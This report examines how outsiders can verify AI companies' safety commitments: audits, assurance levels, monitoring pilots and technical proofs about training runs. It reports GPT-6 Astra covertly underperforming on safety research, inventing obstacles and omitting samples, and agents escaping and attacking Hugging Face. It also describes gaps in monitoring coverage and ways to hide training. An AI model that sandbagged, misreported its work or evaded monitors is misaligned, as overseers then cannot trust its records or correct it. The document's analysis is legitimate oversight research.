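A precise promise is easier to test because anyone can compare it with the result. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for programming, so the dispute shifted from the score to which models the rule covered.

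xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking came in at 49%, just inside the limit. One result close to a limit isn't suspicious by itself, but a published limit does give a developer something to aim for. A model could learn to lie less on the benchmark without becoming more honest elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They also suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, explaining what they did for each commitment and what they would have done anyway. Governments haven't always followed this advice. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the heads of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September 2026 that commits them to "robust internal controls". As with "appropriate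 frequency", two honest people could disagree about whether the same controls are robust.

Some vagueness may be justified. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, who sees SB 53's open-endedness as arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. A limit on one benchmark can become useless within months. But a company could still promise to publish its exact threshold before each test, so that the threshold could change over time but the company could not choose it after seeing the score.

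### Rewriting the promise

A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to say that if a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would put particular safeguards in place or pause. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the central commitment to pause development if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

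Gallagher reports two reasons given by people at Anthropic. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think this had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments.

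Karnofsky argues that the old policy threatened the quality of evidence, because an unfavourable result from Anthropic's own tests could have forced a ruinously expensive pause. This gave the people who ran and interpreted those tests a strong reason to find that a model was safe. With no automatic pause, Anthropic may report dangerous capabilities more candidly, as Lacker and Weinberg's model would suggest, but it also has less reason to act on them.

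Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Gallagher takes the February decision as confirmation. On this view, the pause commitment was least reliable in the situation Anthropic wrote it for.

Kaplan and the critics largely agree about the cause. Both think competition makes it very hard for one company to keep a demanding promise alone. Kaplan argues from this that Anthropic should not be bound when its rivals aren't, while Gallagher concludes that an outside party should set minimum standards for all the companies.

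Anthropic published the new version openly, and nobody falsified a record. An auditor who compares the company's conduct with version 3.0 might correctly find full compliance, but that would not reassure someone who had trusted the earlier version's promise to pause. Readers have to compare the versions to notice the difference, so it matters that someone outside the company keeps copies of the old ones. SB 53 offers limited protection because, as Johnston pointed out during the Codex dispute, it lets developers change their frameworks.

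### A delay that only the company can see

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. No rule had required the delay, which Anthropic announced nine months after dropping its commitment to pause. Amodei said no incident had prompted it and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

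| Question | What an outsider can tell from the announcement |
|---|---|
| Has Anthropic committed itself in public? | Yes, with a length, a reason and a named executive |
| Has it stopped releasing new frontier models to everyone? | Largely, because customers would notice a release |
| When would pretraining have started otherwise? | Nothing beyond Anthropic's word |
| Has pretraining really not begun? | Nothing beyond Anthropic's word |
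| What are the computers doing in the meantime? | Only that smaller-scale research continues |
| Will security and alignment be better by January? | Only that this is the aim |

The original start date is the hardest of these to check. Large projects often run late for ordinary reasons, such as a chip shortage or faulty data. A company whose training run was six weeks late for such a reason could easily describe the delay as a safety measure. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but the announcement would look the same if it had. An internal schedule from before the decision would be much better evidence, particularly if someone outside the company had received a copy at the time.

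The line between pretraining and smaller-scale research also matters because six weeks of experiments might improve the next model's design enough to make up for some of the lost time. OpenAI's August announcement had the same weakness. It gave more detail, including an estimate that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, but outsiders could not check that figure or confirm that the training had stopped.

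Even a genuine delay may not achieve much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. They based the estimate on a model of AI progress, not on observations at Anthropic, and it doesn't measure how much the security work might help.

Anthropic is less likely to lie outright about when pretraining started because employees would know if it had started in December, and SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. These deterrents do much less to prevent an overly favorable account of the original plan, because plans change often and few people may know exactly what the last one was. To check the start date without relying on employees, an outsider would need access to the company's records or technical proof of how it had used its computers.

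## Outside reviews of AI companies: access, evidence and levels of confidence

Only someone with access to Anthropic's internal plans could check whether the company really postponed its next training run. A third-party compliance review gives an independent body this kind of access so it can assess whether a company followed a policy, standard or law.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how an outside reviewer could test whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework. The reviewer would take the framework as given, so a company that ran the weak tests its framework called for would be in compliance. Judging whether the tests were strong enough would require a separate "adequacy review".

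By May 2025 Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission compliance reviews. It is unclear whether either has since completed one or published the result.

Some other outside assessments examine risk rather than compliance, and a company could follow its framework fully and still pose the risks they find. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses non-public information from AI companies to judge whether their internal AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), this conclusion applied to minimal rogue deployments at all four companies in the study.

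Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely, partly because people tend to work more carefully when they expect an audit, though the supporting research comes from other fields. A review would also inform people who now have to take the company's word that it complies, including its board. A developer that trusts its rivals' safeguards may feel less pressure to rush out an untested model.

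### Who would review, and what they would see

No single kind of firm has all the necessary skills. Homewood and colleagues rate six candidates:

| Possible reviewer | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firm | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation organisation | High | Low | Medium |
| Consulting firm | Low | Low | High |
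| AI audit firm | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firm | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firm | Low | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and at least one of them works for METR, one of the evaluation organisations they name. They prefer a team, such as an accounting firm that hires an evaluation organisation as a subcontractor. Law firms have an unusual advantage because legal privilege can protect what staff tell them, but a company could also use that privilege to keep the findings from the public.

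The evidence matters at least as much as the reviewer. Suppose a framework promises that staff will alert the board within a day if a model crosses a danger threshold. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four tiers, which would look something like this:

- Structural: an organisation chart and board minutes show who is responsible for the alert.
- Procedural: a written procedure and past approval emails show how it should travel.
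- Operational: interviews and staff messages show what people do when a worrying result comes in.
- Technical: system logs and test results show when the model crossed the threshold.

A company can draw up an organisation chart without sending a single alert, so the chart is very weak evidence that alerts are sent (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Messages, test results and log entries that all agree are much harder to invent, but they are also the records a company least wants to show outsiders.

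### Turning a promise into something to check

A reviewer could mark each promise in the framework as kept or broken with little effort, but this works badly when the promise is vague. Homewood and colleagues quote a line from Anthropic's framework of the time, which said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. The company could not break that promise, because "may" allowed it to seek input or not.

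For more ambitious reviews, they favour translating each promise into controls instead. For example, the company might aim to keep a model's safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough, accurate after release. The controls could include two named people who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of the main threats, and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then picks some controls at random and looks for proof that they exist.

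Reviewers can check whether a company follows its controls more easily than whether those controls achieve their aim, so a company may do the first without the second (means–ends decoupling). For example, the two monitors may hold every meeting and still miss that the safety case is wrong.

Homewood and colleagues also describe more and less ambitious versions of a review. In the least ambitious, an accounting firm reads organisation charts and board minutes at a time that suits the company. The company then announces that a review took place. It does not have to disclose the result, and it delays nothing if the reviewer finds a problem. Almost any company could get through this, so the public would learn very little from the announcement.

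A more ambitious version adds an evaluation organisation, internal procedures and staff interviews, and happens every year. The company publishes the overall result and delays certain actions, such as a release, until it has fixed the most important failures. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either version as their first review.

Staff may behave better when an annual review is due, as they may before any announced inspection. A review before each major release would encourage good behaviour when it is most useful, but it might also delay the release, which companies are likely to resist.

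### Four levels of assurance

Two reviews can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore propose that every audit of an AI developer state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some with safety filters off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Auditor assumes there is none |
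| AAL-2 | Months | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | That the samples are representative | Auditor assumes the company isn't actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Auditor assumes it is possible and can catch most of it |
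| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | Auditor assumes a well-funded company is trying hard to cheat |

The level describes how confident the auditor is in the findings, whether they are favorable or unfavorable. In an AAL-3 audit, the auditor could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

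Higher levels also cover more of the company, which matters because an audit can be right about the system it examined and still give a false impression of the developer. An audit of OpenAI's public products in July 2026 would have missed the unreleased model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Even an accurate audit can go out of date when the company gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically after such a change.

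They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. For the most advanced developers, they propose AAL-2 as the near-term goal. One possible definition of that group is companies that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the best one then available.

At the end of 2025, most outside reviews fell short of even the lower target. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and examined models much more than how companies made decisions. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist, although they count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible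 in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and at least about $1 million for an AAL-2 audit. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. An AAL-2 audit would cost a large developer about as much as a single maximum fine under SB 53.

### One claim at every level

A hypothetical example shows how the extra access helps. A developer's framework requires 40 tests for dangerous capabilities, and the developer announces, "We ran all required dangerous-capability tests before release." It ran only 38. Two biology tests kept crashing, and the team released the model without them.

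| Level | Evidence about the claim | How the two missing tests could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | A published summary with one average score for each field | An average doesn't show how many tests went into it |
| AAL-1 | The company's list of tests, a manager's signed statement, the auditor's own tests of the model | The list says "complete" and the auditor believes it |
| AAL-2 | A sample of raw run records, interviews with testers, an independent rerun of some tests | The sample leaves them out, or someone has invented the records |
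| AAL-3 | All run records, internal messages, accounts of computer use, observation of the release decision | Someone has tampered with the systems that produce these records |
| AAL-4 | Signed records from the hardware, surprise visits, several independent audit teams | Someone has found a way to cheat that no expert anticipated |

At AAL-1, the auditor's own tests may show that the model is fairly harmless, but that wouldn't help establish whether the company did what it claims to have done.

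Raw run records are direct evidence of which tests a company ran. A good record gives the start time, the exact version of the model, the settings, every answer and the score. If records are missing for two of 40 tests, an AAL-2 auditor who picks eight tests at random has only about a 36% chance of picking at least one of those two. It would be better to ask for all 40 records, which takes little time, and to sample only when rerunning tests, which is slow. The records should also show whether the company tested the model it released or an earlier version, because accurate records can still be for the wrong model.

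Rerunning a test can show that a published score was wrong, but not that the company ran the test before release. A company that skipped the test and ran it a week after launch would still have a reproducible score. To establish the date, the auditor needs a record that the testing team couldn't write later, such as the computer cluster's list of jobs. If the company is willing to falsify that list too, the auditor needs the stronger methods of AAL-3 or AAL-4, including hardware attestation.

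Interviews may be the quickest way to find the gap. An auditor who asks the biology testers which tests gave them trouble could learn about the crashes in ten minutes if the testers feel free to talk.

None of this helps if the framework asks only for "appropriate" tests, because the company could then argue at any level that the 38 tests were enough.

### Three weeks inside the companies

Two exercises in 2026 went deeper than ordinary outside testing. In the first, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its own AI agents. Anthropic had described many of these defences in a published report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. According to METR (2026), the researcher found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched, but none severely undermined the sabotage report's major claims.

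This tested a self-attestation against what it described, which reading alone could not have done. It covered only some of the systems, though, and a three-week search that finds several weaknesses has probably missed others.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, carried out a similar pilot at OpenAI, each sending one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff.

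In October, METR reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. The researchers also found vulnerabilities in the existing monitoring. For GPT-5.5 and stronger models, they estimated that the system could monitor between 75% and 94% of the traffic from agents inside the company, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. This range doesn't show whether the uncovered traffic contained the riskiest work.

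OpenAI had already admitted in August that its monitoring had gaps. The pilot added a figure and confirmation from people who had seen the code. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so their findings also describe roughly what was in place when the attack happened.

OpenAI then widened its monitoring. By late October it covered every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reports that monitoring also covers all internal deployments that use tools. OpenAI also told the researchers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Most of the evidence for the improvement therefore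 again comes from OpenAI itself.

OpenAI reported a test in which it replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* also describes a real escape in September, which the monitoring flagged within 15 minutes.

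The September case is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI already knew about the July attack when it improved the system, and it would have been surprising if the new version had missed it. But nobody can calculate a detection rate from one success, because escapes that the monitors missed might not have been counted.

The OpenAI pilot doesn't fit neatly into one assurance level. The researchers' access to code and staff went beyond AAL-1, but they had only three weeks and examined one system. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities* explains that the pilot was never meant to give the public a full picture of the monitoring. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. If that access lasts for months at a time and extends across the company, the resulting reviews could come much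 closer to AAL-2.

### When an AI system writes the record

OpenAI's researchers use AI agents in safety research, so some of the records a reviewer would read come from a model. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI published evidence that such records can mislead even when every employee is honest.

In August, some OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was making strangely little progress on safety work. According to OpenAI's report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. One researcher's project stalled for days, then moved quickly after a switch to another model, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

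To measure the effect, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. It then scored the work against a list the model could not see. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety versions and 16% in the others. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

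Open refusals account for little of this gap. It was still 5 percentage points when OpenAI excluded the cases where Astra refused. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also excluded every case in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt.

OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious. Adding an instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger, and a search of the model's reasoning found no sign of a strategy to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. But OpenAI couldn't rule out motives that never appear in the written reasoning.

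In everyday use inside the company, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to help less without saying so in 0.25% of safety-related tasks, compared with 0.11% of ordinary capability research tasks. The true rate of covert underperformance is probably higher, because the reasoning showed no obvious decision of this kind in most of the sessions that first worried the researchers. OpenAI's automatic monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment in those sessions either.

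Suppose the developer with 40 tests asks an AI agent to run one of the biology tests, and the agent falsely reports that it can't because it lacks a permission. The staff believe the agent and record the test as "blocked". Or suppose the agent drops some of the questions without mentioning it, as Astra did with samples in some of OpenAI's safety evaluations. In either case, the company would publish a false result in good faith. An auditor at AAL-2 who correctly assumed that nobody at the company was lying would still be wrong to trust the record.

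In September, OpenAI recommended that developers keep agents' transcripts in storage that prevents later edits, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If an agent invented an obstacle in its transcript, this storage would preserve the false account too.

A rerun is more useful, as long as the auditor uses a different model or does the work by hand, because the same model could produce the same excuse again. Auditors could also use OpenAI's method of giving an agent matched tasks with known answers to check how reliable its reports on safety work are before relying on them. OpenAI found that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to a and quoted passage in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

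### Secrets, scarce experts and invitations

AI companies worry that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals. Homewood and colleagues take this risk seriously and cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though those third parties were not necessarily reviewers. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

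The OpenAI pilot shows that companies can reduce this risk without refusing access. OpenAI staff accompanied the visiting researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. A company can also log every file a reviewer opens and divide the work so that no reviewer sees everything.

Deciding what the public may read is harder. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. There may be good reasons to hide the details of a weakness, but a reader can't tell whether a redaction protects a system or the company's reputation. A reviewer could at least state whether the missing passages would change the conclusion. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be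 more transparent.

Another objection is that too few people can do this work. If an AAL-2 audit took ten people four months, auditing a dozen developers once a year would require 40 people working full-time. Many of the best candidates hold shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning such shares directly but let other specialists take part if they disclose theirs. Mixed teams also help, since an accountant can check whether a release committee met and leave the biology tests to a biologist. These measures would not quickly produce more experts, so auditors would probably have to start with the most capable developers.

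Auditors have a conflict of interest when the company they review pays them. Gujarat's auditors became far more accurate under a package of reforms that, among other changes, stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors. Reviewers of AI companies may depend on the company for income, access, or both. Brundage and colleagues note that fixing the fee in advance isn't enough, because an auditor may still soften a report in the hope of being hired again.

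Other professions often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. That threshold would be hard to apply to AI audits, because a firm whose only clients were five equally large AI developers would get 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues would prefer that auditors be paid by someone other than the company they audit, and at AAL-3 they require it. They wanted to see progress on alternative funding by the end of 2026.

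A non-profit that takes no money from a developer still needs an invitation to review it, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to give one. A reviewer who publishes an embarrassing report may not be invited back. METR and Redwood reported flaws at OpenAI, which suggests that reviewers who depend on access don't always keep quiet about problems, but we only hear about the reviews that companies agreed to.

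Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. This puts pressure on the company only if the public knows about the refusal. Their proposed audit report would list what the auditor could not examine and why.

### What employees can add

A company decides which files a reviewer sees and often whom they meet. Employees who come forward on their own are valuable because the company hasn't selected them. At OpenAI, researchers complained about the model Astra before tests measured the problem. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring there, said publicly that he was "very worried" the model was sabotaging safety tasks it didn't like, according to the news site Transformer. The case shows that staff can notice things that automatic monitors miss, though it wasn't whistleblowing in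 the usual sense, since OpenAI investigated and published the results itself.

Employees also have reasons to keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues list fear of retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, confidentiality agreements, and pay that depends on the company's success. If disclosing a skipped test would delay a release and lower the value of everyone's shares, a whole team may prefer not to mention it.

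An outsider can learn more from the absence of complaints when more people would have known about a violation. Suppose each person who knows about a skipped test has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is 27% if three people know and about 96% if 30 know. The absence of complaints is therefore some evidence that a company isn't ignoring its framework on a large scale, but very weak evidence about a decision that three executives made in a meeting. If each person's choice to report depends on what colleagues do, even 30 people may all stay silent.

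Companies and lawmakers can raise that 10%. SB 53 gives some whistleblowers legal protection. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews, and a clear statement of what confidentiality agreements allow staff to tell a reviewer. Brundage and colleagues would add bounties at AAL-4 for people who reveal theft or unaccounted-for computing power.

Bounties might also attract exaggerated reports, and an honest employee may know only part of the story. For example, a tester might see a test crash on Tuesday and not know that it ran successfully on Thursday. Specific reports are easier to check. If an employee reports that "the second biology test never finished," an auditor can quickly check the run records, whatever the employee's motive. An auditor can do very little with a claim like "this company doesn't care about safety."

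## Technical proofs about training runs and tests

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, uses megawatts of electricity and leaves a trail of files. An outsider may therefore be able to check a claim about one without relying on what employees choose to report. This works only for claims about computation:

| Claim | Can a technical check settle it? |
|---|---|
| "We ran this test on this model, and it scored 12%" | Yes, because the model, the test and the score are all data |
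| "We trained this model on this data" | Yes, if the checker can repeat parts of the training |
| "None of our training runs used more than 10^25 operations" | Only for chips the checker knows about |
| "The test would have revealed any dangerous ability" | No, that depends on how good the test is |
| "Managers weighed the result seriously" | No, a computer has no record of it |

An operation here is one addition or multiplication, and 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The third claim is harder to prove than the first two because it is negative. A single signed record can prove that a test took place, but proving that no large run took place requires accounting for every chip that could have been used for one.

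The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly concludes that researchers can't yet reliably verify a model's inner workings for other parties, but that computing power is one of the most promising things to check.

### Re-running parts of a training run

During training, a computer feeds data to a model in batches and slightly adjusts the model's weights after each one. Developers routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to turn these files into evidence:

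1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it and computes a hash of the weights in its memory. It stores the hash where the developer can't change it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with the data in order, the settings and the checkpoints.
3. An inspector picks chips at random from a register of owners, reads their hashes and asks for the transcripts that produced those weights.
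4. The inspector re-runs a few segments, each from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results with the developer's.

If they match, the transcript shows how much computation the run used and what data went into it. To protect trade secrets, the re-runs would take place on a separate cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections.

Suppose training runs are limited to 10^25 operations and a developer owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Shavit estimates that an inspector would have to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of twice the limit within 30 days of its end. This assumes each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. If the limit were about 30 times lower, roughly the size of GPT-3's training run, the inspector would have to examine about 24,000 chips a year.

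Re-running segments takes a lot of computation, so *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a test that takes less. The paper reports that a model does unusually well on data it has just trained on. The checkpoint after segment 7 should therefore show the strongest memorization of segment 7's data, and a made-up checkpoint won't. Testing 1% of the data this way, along with the paper's other new checks, adds about 1.3% to the computation used for the original training.

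To stop a developer from inventing a second dataset that would lead to the same final weights, the scheme also uses a hash of the whole dataset to determine the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one sentence in the dataset would change both, so the invented version would no longer match the checkpoints.

In experiments on GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and on published models with up to a billion, these tests exposed fake checkpoints and skipped data. The memory test can't find undeclared data, because the inspector doesn't know what to test for. The only way to find it is to re-run a segment that contains it. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so if two had contained undeclared data, an inspector re-running three at random would have had about a 31% chance of picking at least one of them. A large addition makes the weights jump, so the inspector can see where to look,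 but a modest one in a few segments can go undetected. The scheme for fixing the data order also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

### Exact copies and quicker checks

Repeating a training run rarely reproduces the original weights exactly. Computers round after each step, so the order in which numbers are added can change the answer. If a machine keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. As *Hawkeye* (2026) explains, different chips, or the same chip on a different schedule, can therefore give different results for the same calculation. The inspector has to allow for some difference, and a cheat can try to stay within that allowance.

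Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the difference by forcing every machine to calculate in the same order. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s over about a month. It published the data, the code and a hash for every step, so anyone can replay a step on one ordinary machine and expect an exact match. Training ran about five times slower than with standard software, or nearly seven times slower with hashing included. The run had about 85,000 steps, too many for one machine to realistically replay, so the scheme relies on many volunteers each checking some of them.

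In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) accept less certainty in exchange for much lower overhead. Their software takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update, links the fingerprints in a hash chain, and replays a random 1% of the updates while training continues. For a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs (the chips used for most AI work), the software made training at most 19% slower and increased memory use by at most 11%.

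If replaying a false update always reveals that it is false, a trainer who fakes 300 updates has about a 95% chance of being caught, but one who fakes ten has less than a 10% chance. The results also depend on a sealed program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or alter this program, but a well-funded cheat would probably attack it first.

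Cryptographers are working on a way to avoid both the re-runs and the sealed program. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone confirm that a calculation was correct without repeating it or seeing the private data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that an answer came from a particular model, proofs that each training step was correct, and proofs that the training had some property, such as adding noise to protect privacy. But proofs of training are slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million weights.

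### Running a test inside a sealed computer

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the owner's software. It can produce a hardware attestation, a signed statement of what software it loaded. The signing key comes from the manufacturer, so the statement doesn't rest on the developer's word, as a self-attestation does.

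Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to run safety tests for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other:

1. The sealed environment starts from published software, and the hardware signs a hash of that software together with a new encryption key.
2. The developer and the auditor both check the signature. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. Neither can see what the other sent.
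3. The environment runs the test and produces a score.
4. It publishes the score in a public log, with a signed statement that ties it to hashes of the model and the test.
5. A user can later ask for proof that the model answering them is the one in the log.

This could help catch the developer who claimed to have run 40 dangerous-capability tests but had run only 38. An auditor would find 38 signed results and ask for the other two. Because each new environment has a new key, the auditor must also resend the test for every run, and so knows if the developer keeps retrying for a better score.

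The prototype ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. A test that needs 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes and cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents, about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues give an overhead of 21.7 times, but they compared a GPU with an ordinary processor without a sealed environment.

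They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which cut the share of general-knowledge questions it answered correctly from 58.9% to 51.4%. The software can certify that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

Newer hardware removes much of this overhead. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that sealed environments couldn't span several GPUs, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that they can on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with encrypted links between the GPUs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of using a model on a sealed GPU below 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured an attestation time of about 1.2 seconds on a server with an H200 GPU.

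The more serious problems concern what the signature covers. A developer could submit a harmless version of the model for testing and release a different one. The hashes would show the switch only if somebody compared them. If the model deliberately does badly on the test, the hardware will sign an accurate record of a misleading score.

Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and physical attacks are a particular worry when the developer owns the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that designers of recent sealed environments have given up some resistance to such attacks to gain speed. One remedy is to put the machine in a building the developer doesn't control. Schnabl and colleagues suggest another, repeating the test on hardware from several manufacturers. This makes a result harder to forge, but a single broken environment could then leak the model.

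### Counting chips and measuring power

Re-runs and sealed tests can support claims about the models a developer declares. Finding out whether there was also an undeclared model requires counting all the computing the developer could have done.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the basic method, compute accounting. The inspector uses the number of chips to calculate the most computation they could have done. The developer then declares what the chips were used for, and the inspector verifies a sample of those declarations. If the computation left unaccounted for is too small for a forbidden run, no such run took place on those chips.

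The remainder can be hard to calculate. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations may have used 1.5 × 10^25. This could make an honest developer appear to be hiding something, or let a dishonest one blame repeated operations for a real gap.

The inspector also needs to know how many chips there are. Shavit would register each one when it leaves the factory and record every sale. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training, so new production is fairly easy to follow. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by then, and governments may not be able to find them all.

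Electricity offers a check on what the chips were doing. Training alternates between heavy calculation and a pause while the chips exchange results, often about once a second, so the power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users' questions, known as inference, is less regular. Three studies from 2026 used power and related signals to tell the two apart:

| Study | What it measured | Result without disguise | Result when the operator tried to hide training |
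|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters built into the chips, on up to 8 GPUs | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into a single GPU | 97% accuracy | At least 98% detected with an added rule; hiding cost 28–69% of training speed |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power for a whole data centre, simulated | At least 96% of training detected in five-minute samples | At least 87% of runs detected within a day |

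*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the cheapest method, since the counters are already there and don't slow the chip down. But the operator controls the software that reads them and could make it report false numbers, so the method needs protected hardware. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoided this problem with a probe that an auditor could own and clamp around the power cables. Somebody would have to install such probes inside the data centre and guard them.

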